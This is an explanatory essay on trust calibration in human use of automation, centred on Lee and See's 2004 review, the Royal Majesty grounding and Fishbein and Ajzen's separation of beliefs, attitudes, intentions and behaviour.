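# Trust calibration and the separation of beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the study of automation use

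## Why the study of automation turned to trust

Research on trust in automation examines how people come to depend on machines that do part of their work, and whether they depend on them to the right degree. It belongs to human factors, the study of people working with technical systems, and its early subjects were mostly pilots, ships' officers and operators of industrial plants. Much of its current vocabulary comes from *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review by John D. Lee and Katrina A. See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. An autopilot controls a process, and a satellite navigation receiver transforms radio signals into a position. A program that drafts a legal brief also fits the definition, so AI advisers and agents count as automation too.

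### Misuse and disuse

A good deal of the harm from automation comes from how people use it rather than from breakdowns. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the two main errors. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. They link misuse to poor monitoring and biased decisions. They write that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which happen because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

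When faults are rare, even an accurate alarm can be false most of the times it sounds. Suppose one check in every 1,000 has a fault, and the alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 1,000 checks it will sound about eleven times, and ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns from this to ignore the alarm is responding reasonably, but will still miss the real fault. Parasuraman and Riley also describe the "abuse" of automation, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the people who remain in it. This can lead operators into either error.

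Lee and See open their review with two cases of misuse and one of disuse. In one misuse case, the crew of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control, even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. Lee and See describe the case in one sentence and don't identify the flight or date, so it can illustrate misuse but can't support much more.

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was killed or injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver separated at a connection about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead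 reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's heading and speed without accounting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed two abbreviations on a screen about three inches high. The autopilot kept steering by the estimates while the wind and sea pushed the ship westward, until it was about 17 miles off its track.

All the watch officers testified that they had not seen the abbreviations. They plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the electronic map and both were wrong. The bridge also had an alarm for bad position data, which compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. But the receiver had also fallen back on dead reckoning, using the same compass and speed log, so the two positions were nearly identical and the alarm could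 not sound.

The crew had other chances to notice the error. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but did not confirm it by eye. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. He did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system on the bridge, gave the correct position at the place where the ship grounded.

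Lee and See write that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. The NTSB gives a figure of more than 34 hours, and its timings roughly support this. The ship sailed at noon on 9 June, the satellite data first failed at 12:52, and the ship ran aground at 22:25 the next evening, about 34 and a half hours after departure and 33 and a half after the first failure.

The NTSB put the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first in its statement of probable cause, but it also cited inadequate training, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. Overreliance describes what the officers did, and their state of mind has to be inferred. The NTSB thought they may have stopped comparing two sources of position because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years. That is plausible, but nobody had measured how much they trusted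 it.

The case of disuse comes from Shoshana Zuboff's field research on the computerisation of work, published as a book in 1988. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers, and their mills lost part of the benefit. Lee and See also quote a boiler operator Zuboff interviewed, who used to judge the boiler by its sound and the furnace by the colour of the fire, while other men went by smell. After computerisation, the operator told Zuboff, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." In *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review of Zuboff's book in The Christian Science Monitor, another worker compares the change to driving at speed with the lights out while someone else works the accelerator. The boiler operator had lost the evidence he had used to tell whether things were going well, so stubbornness may not explain such reactions.

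All three cases treat reliance as all or nothing. Lee and See concede that this is a simplification. Real automation often has many modes, and people can rely on it to varying degrees.

### Why operators cannot simply check the machine

Operators' trust in a machine matters largely because they can rarely see at every moment how well it is working. If they could, they would be able to rely on it when it worked and take over when it did not. Lee and See give several reasons why they rarely can, and the Royal Majesty illustrates these reasons fairly well.

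Modern automation is too complex for most users to understand completely. Raytheon had designed the ship's receiver to mark its data as invalid whenever it switched to dead reckoning. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read that mark, because its designers did not expect a device that identified itself as a GPS receiver to send anything except GPS positions. The NTSB held that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the mark. An officer on the bridge could hardly have known about the problem, since it lay in the format of the data passed between the two machines.

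Users also learn what the machine is doing through a display. Lee and See note that direct observation is often impractical or impossible, so people see only what the designers chose to show, in the form they chose. The ship's electronic map, for example, showed a detailed and convincing picture of a vessel on its proper course, while the warning that the picture was unreliable was just a few letters on another screen. The NTSB concluded that the officers were, in effect, "sailing the map display".

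Procedures also fail to foresee some situations. The officers knew that GPS positions could go wrong, because they had been through episodes in which the position data became erratic, the map jumped about and the alarm went off. They had learned to recognise that failure, but the one that put them aground looked nothing like it.

The officers could still have caught the error by comparing the GPS with the Loran-C receiver, especially as the ship neared land, and the NTSB found that they should have done so. But checking takes time and attention, and an operator who verified everything would gain little from the automation. So operators have to decide how much to check without full knowledge of the machine.

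### Trust as a guide to reliance

Lee and See's central claim is that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully and the situation calls for more than following a procedure. In these conditions, they argue, people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. Trust matters less in stable, well-ordered settings, where rules cover nearly everything that happens. Even where trust influences reliance, it does not determine it alone. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

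To state the claim properly, Lee and See need four terms that everyday speech runs together:

- A *belief* is what a person takes to be true of a system, for example that it is right nine times in ten.
- *Trust* is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.
- An *intention* is a person's plan or willingness to rely on the system, which circumstances may still prevent.
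- *Reliance* is the behaviour of using the system or acting on its output.

Other authors have used "trust" to mean the willingness to rely on a system, or even the resulting behaviour, and Lee and See argue against both uses. For them, good trust matches what the system can do, a match they call calibration. More trust is therefore not always better, and they advise designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust.

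### From Sheridan to the 2004 review

The idea that people trust or distrust machines in a meaningful sense was about thirty years old by then. Lee and See credit it to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who argued in 1975, and again with a co-author in 1984, that trust might shape how people deal with automation just as it shapes how they deal with each other. Bonnie Muir developed the idea in a 1987 paper that applied to machines a theory of how trust grows between people. The paper is one of the two works that Lee and See cite for the notion of calibration. Muir then studied trust in machines in the laboratory. Lee and Neville Moray published experiments in 1992 and 1994 in which they tracked people's trust as they ran a simulated plant whose automatic controllers developed faults.

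By the early 2000s there were many such studies, but their findings seemed to conflict and no one had yet brought them together. Lee and See set out to do this in *Trust in automation*, published in the journal *Human Factors* in spring 2004 and classed by PubMed as a review. Its figures come from earlier studies, some of them Lee's, and it reports no new experiment. It contributes a set of definitions and a conceptual model. The model is a diagram of how information about a system leads to beliefs, then trust, then an intention, then reliance, and how reliance in turn affects what a person learns about the system. The diagram organises the evidence and suggests what to test, but it does not predict how much reliance will change when trust changes by a given amount. Lee and See call the design guidance they draw from it tentative.

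The evidence available to Lee and See calls for some caution, for two reasons. First, most of the studies used microworlds, which are simulations that keep only the essentials of a real system so that the experimenter can control what happens. Lee and See cite field studies of cockpits, ships and process plants as a sign that trust is more than a laboratory artefact. Second, much of the theory comes from research on trust between people, in marriages, firms and markets, and machines differ from people in important ways. A machine has no intentions of its own, although it reflects those of its designers, and it does not care whether its user seems trustworthy.

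Lee and See describe an experiment from 2000 in which Lewandowsky and two colleagues compared trust in automation with trust in people. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another human operator but was in fact the same controller. In both conditions trust fell quickly when the controller began to perform badly, which suggests that trust in machines and trust in people respond to evidence in a similar way. But participants' willingness to delegate to the supposed human also depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared, which made no difference with the machine. Delegation was also more closely tied to trust when the partner was a machine. These results give some support for studying reliance on automation through trust, but also a reason to check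 findings about human relationships before applying them to machines.

### The account in research on AI

Researchers now apply this account far outside cockpits and control rooms. In 2025 Michaela Benk and three colleagues published a survey of twenty-four years of empirical research on trust in AI. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, call trust calibration the dominant framing of AI-assisted decisions, and list medical diagnosis, law enforcement, financial investment and, most recently, advice from large language models among the areas it has reached. They think it has spread too far, because judging whether someone's trust matches a system's performance requires knowing when the system is right, and for many of the decisions people now bring to AI no one can know this, even afterwards. They accept the framing for well-defined problems, so their objection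 does not apply to its older uses. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, uses the account more approvingly, applying Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance to the New York courts' policy on AI in court filings, which took effect in June 2026. Under a model rule that judges may adopt, anyone who files a document written with AI must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations and check the result for invented cases. Williams treats the duty to understand the tool as a demand for calibration, and the choice to accept or override its output as reliance. The documents that impose these duties contain no reference to trust, which Williams finds understandable, since the law regulates conduct rather than attitudes.

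## Lee and See's argument that trust is an attitude

The distinction between trust and reliance that Williams applies to court filings was far from standard when Lee and See wrote about it. Psychologists, sociologists and management researchers had been defining trust for more than forty years but disagreed about what kind of thing it is.

### Three families of definition

In 1967 the psychologist Julian Rotter treated trust as the expectation that one can rely on another person's word or promise. In 1983 the sociologist Bernard Barber described two expectations, that people will do their jobs competently and that people with a duty of care will put others' interests ahead of their own. A skilled, greedy surgeon could deserve trust in her competence but not in her motives. In 1985 Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied close relationships, connected trust with the probability a person assigns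 to future events, which makes trust very hard to distinguish from a belief.

Other researchers put trust closer to action. In 1993, Moorman and two colleagues defined it as willingness to rely on an exchange partner in whom one has confidence. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important and whether or not one can monitor it. Lee and See were arguing against the majority, since they call this the most widely used definition and found 203 citations of the 1995 paper by April 2003, far more than for other work on trust. Both definitions mention the confidence or expectation separately from the willingness, which suggests that both groups already distinguished the two, though they used the word "trust" for the willingness.

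The remaining definitions treat trust as the result of an action, the state of being vulnerable to someone else. Lee and See place Morton Deutsch and Joachim Meyer in this group, and they quote Roderick Kramer, who in 1999 described a state of "perceived vulnerability or risk" that comes from uncertainty about other people's motives. Kramer's wording fits the group badly, because someone can perceive a risk without having acted.

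These differences affect what a study can find. A pilot might expect the autopilot to hold its altitude, prefer to fly by hand, and engage the autopilot because the captain tells her to. She trusts it if trust is an expectation or the state she enters by engaging it, but not if trust is willingness. Researchers using different definitions could therefore report different results even if they agreed about what she expected, preferred and did.

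### Why psychologists separated attitudes from behaviour

Lee and See try to reconcile the definitions of trust by using a framework that the social psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen had developed for another purpose. Early attitude researchers assumed that attitudes guide behaviour but had great difficulty showing it.

In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) describe early evidence that attitudes predict behaviour poorly. In the early 1930s Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple and recorded whether restaurants and hotels served them. Nearly all did, and courteously. LaPiere then wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and almost every answer was no. The study has flaws. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, and Ajzen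 and colleagues think the letter measured an intention rather than an attitude. But other studies also found that attitudes and behaviour were weakly related. In 1937 Stephen Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating, let them mark their own tests, and found virtually no correlation between their attitudes and their cheating. When Allan Wicker reviewed this research in 1969, the correlations were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relation. Wicker doubted that people have stable attitudes that influence both what they say and what they do.

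This was a bad result for attitude research, but researchers could get it only because they had measured attitudes and behaviour separately. If "attitude towards cheating" had meant how much a student cheats, Corey could not have tested whether students' attitudes were related to their cheating.

### Fishbein and Ajzen's framework

Fishbein and Ajzen kept the idea of attitudes and were more careful about where they belong. In their theory of reasoned action, which the University of Pennsylvania's *Introduction* to theories of health behaviour dates to 1967, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. A belief connects an act with an outcome at some level of probability. The attitude towards the act is the person's overall evaluation of it:

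A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

Here b is the strength of each belief, and e is how good or bad the person considers the outcome. The intention to perform the act is a weighted sum of this attitude and the subjective norm (N), which is the pressure a person perceives from people whose opinion matters to them:

I = w₁A + w₂N

Researchers estimate the weights from data, and the estimates vary with the behaviour and the population. Ajzen and Fishbein showed this in 1970 with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When they put players in a cooperative frame of mind, the intention to cooperate depended mainly on the subjective norm, whereas in a competitive frame of mind it depended mainly on the players' own attitudes.

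Suppose a plant operator is deciding whether to switch on an automatic controller for the night. Belief strength runs from 0 to 1 and evaluations from −3 to +3. She gives a probability of 0.9 that the controller will hold the temperature steady (+3), 0.8 that it will free her for other work (+1), and 0.2 that it will fail without warning (−3). Her attitude is the sum of each probability times its evaluation, 2.7 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 2.9. Her supervisor prefers manual control. If that makes the subjective norm −2, and attitude and norm each have a weight of 0.5, her intention is 1.45 − 1 = 0.45, slightly in favour of switching it on.

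Then the controller has a bad week. She lowers the first probability to 0.7 and raises the last to 0.6, and her attitude drops to 2.1 + 0.8 − 1.8 = 1.1. That is still favourable, but her intention is now 0.55 − 1 = −0.45, and she leaves the controller off. Someone who saw only the switch might conclude that she had turned against the controller. In fact she still thinks well of using it, and would have used it under a supervisor who didn't mind. (The numbers are invented. Real scores have no natural unit either, so they are only good for comparing people, or one person at different times, on the same scales.)

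Ajzen later added perceived behavioural control (C), a person's sense of being able to carry out the act, which gives I = w₁A + w₂N + w₃C. Newcastle University's *Theory of planned behaviour* notes that this is control over performing the behaviour rather than over its outcome. In early versions of the theory, perceived control directly helps determine both intention and behaviour. In later versions, it affects how strongly intention leads to behaviour.

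The framework has held up fairly well. In the meta-analyses that Ajzen and colleagues review, average correlations with intention were 0.45 to 0.60 for attitudes towards the act, 0.34 to 0.42 for subjective norms and 0.35 to 0.46 for perceived control. Intention correlated at about 0.53 with behaviour. Perceived control explained only about 2 percent more of the variation in behaviour on average, but the effect varied. It added 1 percent for people attending an exercise class, who mostly felt in control, and 12 percent for smokers, who mostly did not feel they could stop.

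Correlations could still come from a common cause, so experiments are stronger evidence. In 47 experiments that changed people's intentions, the intentions changed by 0.66 of a standard deviation on average and the behaviour by 0.36. This is decent evidence that intentions affect behaviour, though behaviour changes much less than intentions do. The studies covered behaviours such as exercise and condom use, so the figures don't carry over to automation, but the general pattern might.

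### The argument

Lee and See put trust in the place of the attitude and reliance in the place of the behaviour. Their argument for doing so is short, and it helps to spell out the steps:

1. Reliance has several causes besides trust.
2. A word that covers both trust and the behaviour hides which of these causes was at work.
3. Anyone who wants to explain reliance, or change it, needs to know which cause was at work.
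4. So "trust" should name the attitude alone.

The first premise is easy to support. Lee and See list factors besides trust that affect whether people rely on automation: workload, self-confidence, the effort of engaging the automation, perceived risk, lack of time and mistakes in configuring the system. Operators also experiment, knowingly letting performance suffer to see how a controller behaves. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and three colleagues, people were more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated aid. The researchers could notice this mismatch only because they had recorded both stated preferences and behaviour.

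As for the second premise, if "trust" means relying, then "she relied on it because she trusted it" is true by definition and explains nothing. Using the word for the intention to rely is a smaller mistake of the same kind, because that intention depends on self-confidence, workload and other factors as well as trust. Lee and See don't state the third premise explicitly, but a review meant to guide designers needs it.

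However, the premises show only that the attitude needs its own name, not that the name has to be "trust". One could call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keep "trust" for the intention, as followers of Mayer and colleagues might prefer, and nothing would be lost as long as everyone used the terms consistently. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, in effect keeps both uses, with trust as an attitude, weighed against perceived risk, determining trust as an intention. So part of the disagreement is about words. The premises also don't rule out the view that trust is just a belief, since beliefs are equally separate from behaviour. To exclude that view, Lee and See need the further claim that trust involves feeling as well as information.

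### Four operators who leave the controller off

Four operators on the same kind of shift might each leave the same automatic controller switched off for different reasons. Ana believes it still has a fault that engineers repaired last week. Ben knows about the repair and the controller's record, but he was on duty when it failed and is still uneasy about it. Carla trusts the controller well enough but has more confidence in her own manual control. Dan trusts it and intends to use it, but a series of alarms leaves him no time to set it up.

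| Operator | Beliefs about the controller | Trust | Intention to use it | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | False | Low | No | Telling her about the repair |
| Ben | Accurate | Low | No | Practice with it when little is at stake |
| Carla | Accurate | Fairly high | No | Comparing her results with the controller's |
| Dan | Accurate | High | Yes | A quicker way to engage it |

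The plant's log would contain four identical entries. A manager who defined trust as reliance would conclude that all four operators distrust the controller, and might send them all on a course about how reliable it is. The course would help only Ana, because Ben already knows what it teaches, Carla doesn't dispute it, and Dan needs a better control panel. A manager who defined trust as the intention to rely would correctly distinguish Dan from the others, but would still group Ana, Ben and Carla together.

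Calling trust an attitude distinguishes Carla and Dan from Ana and Ben, who both have low trust. To tell Ana from Ben, a researcher also has to ask what they believe. The table doesn't imply that the controller should be on. If Carla really controls the plant better by hand, her choice is a good one and doesn't need correcting.

Experiments have found people like Carla, at least mistaken ones. Lee and See cite a 1993 study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Some researchers have proposed giving automation the final say when time is very short, because of problems like Dan's. Cases like Ben's are harder to document, and whether they are possible depends on what an attitude is.

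### Trusting a thing and favouring an act

Lee and See's use of Fishbein and Ajzen's theory faces a difficulty. The attitude in the theory's intention formula is towards an act, such as switching on this controller tonight, whereas trust is an attitude towards a thing. The University of Pennsylvania chapter gives the example of a woman who has a thoroughly negative attitude towards breast cancer but a positive one towards mammography. Likewise, an operator might think highly of a controller but consider it unwise to use during plant start-up.

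Ajzen and Fishbein think this difference explains much of the early failure to predict behaviour. Their principle of compatibility requires measures of an attitude and a behaviour to match in action, target, context and time. A general attitude specifies only the target. Ajzen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight studies that varied only how well the measures matched. Attitudes towards the act correlated at 0.54 with a single behaviour, and attitudes towards the object at only 0.13. This suggests that trust in a system will be a poor predictor of whether a person relies on it on a particular occasion. Lee and See do not discuss this problem when they set out the framework.

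Several replies are available, and the one from the definition of trust seems to me the least satisfying on its own.

One reply is that trust already specifies more than a target. Lee and See define it in terms of a person's goals and a situation of uncertainty, so trusting a controller means trusting it to do something. This makes trust more specific but leaves the time and much of the context open.

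It helps more that people can do little with a simple controller except use it or not. The religious attitudes that Fishbein and Ajzen studied in 1974 can lead to many different acts, such as giving money or organising a church picnic. Those attitudes typically predicted any single act poorly, but they correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with a combined score for 100 religious behaviours. With a pump controller, a person's attitude to the controller should be nearly the same as their attitude to using it. The two can differ much more with a system that does many jobs, such as a language model that someone trusts to summarise a contract but would never ask to draft one.

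Operators also tend to know their equipment at first hand, and direct experience makes general attitudes better predictors of behaviour. In a 1977 experiment by Regan and Fazio, some participants tried five types of puzzle, while others only read descriptions and saw solved examples. Interest in the puzzles correlated with two measures of what people then chose to play with, at 0.51 and 0.54 among those who had tried them and at about 0.2 among those who had not.

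The best way to repair Lee and See's account may be to add the attitude towards relying on the system now as a step between trust and intention. According to Russell Fazio's MODE model, a theory of how general attitudes affect particular acts, a strong attitude towards an object influences what a person notices about the consequences of an act. Trust would shape the attitude towards relying in this way, and that attitude would shape the intention. Lee and See come close to this when they write that trust combines with self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the automation to form the intention, but they do not name the combined result.

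### Mandated use

Fishbein and Ajzen's formula has a term for what other people expect, the subjective norm, but Lee and See's diagram has no corresponding influence on intention. This matters when an employer requires people to use a system. Suppose an airline makes its pilots use the autopilot for landings in fog, and one pilot distrusts it. If her attitude is −2, the subjective norm is +3, and their respective weights are 0.3 and 0.7, her intention is −0.6 + 2.1 = 1.5, and she engages the autopilot. In Lee and See's model her trust is low, and none of the other influences on intention explains why she intends to rely on the system anyway.

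Lee and See's diagram places organisational and cultural context over the whole process, and they describe culture partly as a set of social norms. But they discuss these mainly as influences on trust, for example through reputation and gossip. A rule can also lead a pilot to use the autopilot without trusting it any more than before.

A better defence is that Lee and See claim that trust guides reliance where procedures cannot. A strict rule leaves the pilot little choice, so trust explains little of what the pilot does. This defence works for strict rules, but less well for the many workplaces where managers encourage a tool without requiring it. People there still choose whether to use the tool, and their managers' views still influence that choice. Adding the subjective norm to the model would fix this without changing the rest of it. If anything, it would strengthen the case for keeping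 trust and reliance separate, because it adds another cause of reliance besides trust.

### Whether trust is felt or judged

Lee and See describe an attitude as "an affective evaluation of beliefs", which is ambiguous. "Evaluation" suggests a judgement, of the sort Fishbein and Ajzen's sum represents, while "affective" suggests a feeling, which can arise before any judgement. Lee and See's definition of trust has a similar ambiguity. It makes trust the attitude *that* an agent will help, and "an agent will help" is a claim that can be true or false, like the content of a belief.

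Lee and See describe three processes through which people form trust. In the analytic process, a person weighs evidence about the system. In the analogical process, a person relies on categories, rules and reputation, as when people trust an engineer because engineers are trained and regulated. In the affective process, a person reacts emotionally when the system meets or violates expectations. They hold that trust is ultimately an affective response, and that feeling influences analysis more than the reverse.

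Part of Lee and See's evidence comes from a gambling task that Antoine Bechara and colleagues used in the 1990s. Healthy participants began to avoid the risky choices before they could say which choices were risky, and their skin conductance, a physical sign of emotion, rose in anticipation. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, whose reasoning was otherwise intact, kept choosing the immediate rewards and did much worse. This suggests that a person's feelings about an option can differ from what that person could report believing. But nobody in the task was relying on a machine, and the experimenters didn't measure trust, so applying the results to trust in automation is an analogy.

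Fishbein and Ajzen's formula offers another explanation of Ben's case. Two operators can agree that a silent failure has a probability of 0.2 but disagree about how bad it would be. If Ben rates it −3 and a colleague rates it −1, their attitudes to using the controller will differ even though their beliefs about its reliability are the same. This difference looks like perceived risk, which Lee and See treat as separate from trust. Applying the formula to trust would make the stakes part of trust, so the formula suits the attitude towards relying on the system better than it suits trust in the system.

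The matter may be difficult to settle with questionnaires. Psychologists long divided attitudes into thinking, feeling and readiness to act, and in 1969 Thomas Ostrom built a separate set of scales for each, measuring attitudes to the church. A later reanalysis found virtually no evidence that the scales measured different things, though a similar reanalysis of data on birth control found some separation. Ajzen and colleagues report that attitudes based on feeling predict people's choice of dessert better than their choice of computer, for which a more practical evaluation is the better predictor. Choosing whether to use a controller seems closer to choosing a computer, though this may not hold for an operator in an emergency.

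Lee and See could reply that an attitude is an overall evaluation that can come from both judgement and feeling. That is reasonable and enough to separate trust from reliance, but a trainer couldn't use it to decide what to do about Ben. If his low trust is a judgement, better evidence should change it, and if it is mostly a feeling, he may need time with the controller instead.

### The dispute over folk models

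Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a more general doubt in *Human factors and folk models*, published in 2004, the same year as Lee and See's review. They argued that human factors researchers too often explain accidents with everyday psychological notions presented as science. Their main example was complacency, the poor vigilance that researchers attribute to operators of reliable automation. In their view, such notions replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into measurable parts. The notions are also hard to falsify, and researchers easily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended studying performance rather than inner states.

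The criticism could also apply to trust. Someone might say that the officers of the Royal Majesty failed to check their position because they trusted the GPS too much, and then cite that failure as the evidence that they trusted it too much.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They pointed to a large body of experiments on all three. They argued that these states are distinct from performance and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and self-reports.

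For trust, this reply depends on Lee and See's separation of the attitude from the behaviour, because a researcher who defines trust as reliance cannot answer the charge of circularity. If researchers instead ask operators about their trust before a shift and then record what they do, they can find that trust did not predict reliance. Attitude research has produced such a result. Wicker's review found that attitudes often predicted behaviour poorly, contrary to what most psychologists believed, and they then had to specify which attitudes should predict which acts. It is usually too late to run such a test after an accident like the Royal Majesty's, so Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still applies in those cases.

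## The beliefs on which trust in a closed system rests

Ana, the operator, left her controller off because she believed it still had a fault that engineers had already repaired. A colleague would have corrected this belief by telling her about the repair. Most beliefs about automation are harder to check. People who cannot look inside a system can still watch what it does, find out something about how it works, and learn what its makers intended it to do. Lee and See call these three kinds of information performance, process and purpose, a division Lee first made with Neville Moray in 1992.

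### Performance, process and purpose

Performance information covers what the automation does now and has done before, including how reliable and predictable it is. For example, an operator may know that a controller has kept the temperature within limits for a month. Process information covers how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. She has some of this information if she knows that the controller reads a single sensor at the outlet. Purpose information covers why the designers built the automation, and so whether she is using it for something they intended. She may learn from the manual that they meant it for steady running and not for start-up.

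Lee and See match these with the stages that Rempel, Holmes and Zanna described in close relationships, and with three qualities that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman identified in people in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). Mayer and colleagues treated the qualities as causes of trust, separate from trust itself, which fits Lee and See's separation of beliefs from attitudes.

| Information | Question about a machine | Quality in a person | Stage in a close relationship |
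| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | What does it do, and how well? | Ability: the skills to get something done | Predictability |
| Process | How does it work, and does that suit the situation? | Integrity: keeping to principles the other person accepts | Dependability |
| Purpose | Why did the designers build it? | Benevolence: motives in line with the other person's | Faith |

The first row fits well, but the second fits less well, because a person shows integrity by keeping to principles when breaking them would bring some benefit. A controller has nothing to gain by departing from its algorithm and will follow it even where it is wrong for the job. An operator who asks about process mostly wants to know whether the rule fits the situation, which is closer to a question about the designers' ability.

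Process also has the least support in the earlier literature. Lee and See sort the terms from fourteen accounts of trust under their three headings. Seven accounts have terms under all three, and five have none under process. The distinction between process and performance isn't very firm either, since Lee and See list predictability as part of performance in their definition but put it under process when they classify an account from 1967.

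### Inferences, and trust with a single basis

People rarely have all three kinds of information, so they infer the rest. An operator who has watched a controller hold the temperature through several changes of load may conclude that it measures the load and adjusts for it, which is a belief about process. From that she may conclude that the designers meant it for plants where the load varies. Conversely, if she knows that they built it for steady running, she can expect it to work badly during start-up without ever having observed one.

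Lee and See think that trust suffers if these inferences clash with what the person observes, or if beliefs of different kinds clash with each other. As an example of the second, they cite Gabarro's 1978 finding that a gap between the intentions managers conveyed and what they did was particularly damaging. A similar clash could arise if a machine's manual described it as fit to run unattended but the plant's rules required someone to check it every fifteen minutes.

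Lee and See also argue that trust with only one basis is fragile, while trust with several can be quite stable. An operator who knows only the controller's record can't tell whether one bad night came from a blocked sensor or is the first of many, and so begins to doubt the whole record. Someone who understands the process may be able to find the cause and keep trusting the controller when that cause is absent. Similarly, Riley found in 1994 that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. But Lee and See take the general claim from work on organisations and couples. They use it to explain why trust in automation has looked robust in some studies and fragile in others, which is a reasonable guess more than a tested result.

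Lee and See do not discuss how inference complicates the claim. Someone who has only watched a controller may have inferred all three kinds of belief from the same good record. Their trust would look broad, even on a questionnaire that scored the three kinds of belief, but a single failure could undermine all of it.

Fragile trust also lasts until people have a reason to doubt the system. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver built up its good record while using satellites, and that record was no evidence that its dead reckoning was reliable. If the officers based their trust on the record alone, that trust survived the switch to dead reckoning only because the map gave them no reason to doubt the receiver.

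### Weighing, classifying and feeling

Lee and See describe three processes, analytic, analogical and affective, through which the same information can affect trust. The analytic process resembles Fishbein and Ajzen's sum, with probabilities drawn from experience. Lee and See take this process from theories of rational choice in organisations. They consider it useful for working out how much trust would be justified, but they doubt that people usually form trust this way, since even experts seldom calculate consciously or compare every option.

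Judging by category, rule or reputation takes less effort. It can work without direct experience of the system, as an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) illustrates. People tend to respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the delay. Response time is behaviour, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what people believed. Lee and See warn that trust of this kind can collapse in abnormal conditions, because categories and rules describe how things normally go. They cite a 2002 study by Malhotra and Murnighan in which trust between people fell substantially after the binding contracts that had defined their roles were removed.

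Lee and See believe that feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling, and they cite a 2001 paper on risk by George Loewenstein and three colleagues in support. Most of their other evidence is neurological, such as Bechara's gambling experiments. They also cite research on conversation, which found that people judged trustworthiness from faces and voices, and that anonymous computer messages were less effective than meeting in person.

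Hardly any of this evidence involves automation. Zuboff's boiler operator described a feeling about a real machine, but he is only one man. The closest experiment is a brain-imaging study by James Rilling and colleagues (2002), in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Activity rose in the orbital frontal cortex and part of the striatum when a human partner cooperated, but only in the orbital frontal cortex when a computer did. So people seem to react to a cooperative machine somewhat as they react to a cooperative person, but part of the reaction is missing, and it could be the part that matters for trust.

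The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that feelings can influence a choice before a person can state the reasons for it. It does not establish whether feelings dominate when someone decides how far to trust a controller. Lee and See are more careful in places, writing that emotional reactions "may be a critical element of trust".

### When a display stands in for the system

Operators usually observe a display, and Lee and See collect evidence, much of it from the early web, that people respond to display features that have no obvious link to what the system can do. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, Fogg and colleagues (2001) found that a website's credibility depended heavily on what they called "real world feel", which included quick responses, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. A research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph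 of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Other researchers found that cool colours and a balanced layout could induce trust.

Some of these surface features do provide evidence of trustworthiness. A quick response gives a little information about performance, and an organisation that gives its address is easier to hold to account. A cool colour scheme is not evidence of either performance or accountability. Photographs can even reduce trust, because some people see them as manipulative.

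Target cueing is closer to the automation that Lee and See have in mind. In these tasks, a system marks likely targets in an image, and a person decides whether to act on the mark. Yeh and Wickens (2001) found that a more realistic image increased both trust in the cues and reliance on them, though realism does not make a cue more accurate. MacMillan and colleagues (1994) found that degraded images reduced trust. In a 1999 study by Ockerman, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. The Royal Majesty's electronic map may have had the same effect on the watch officers.

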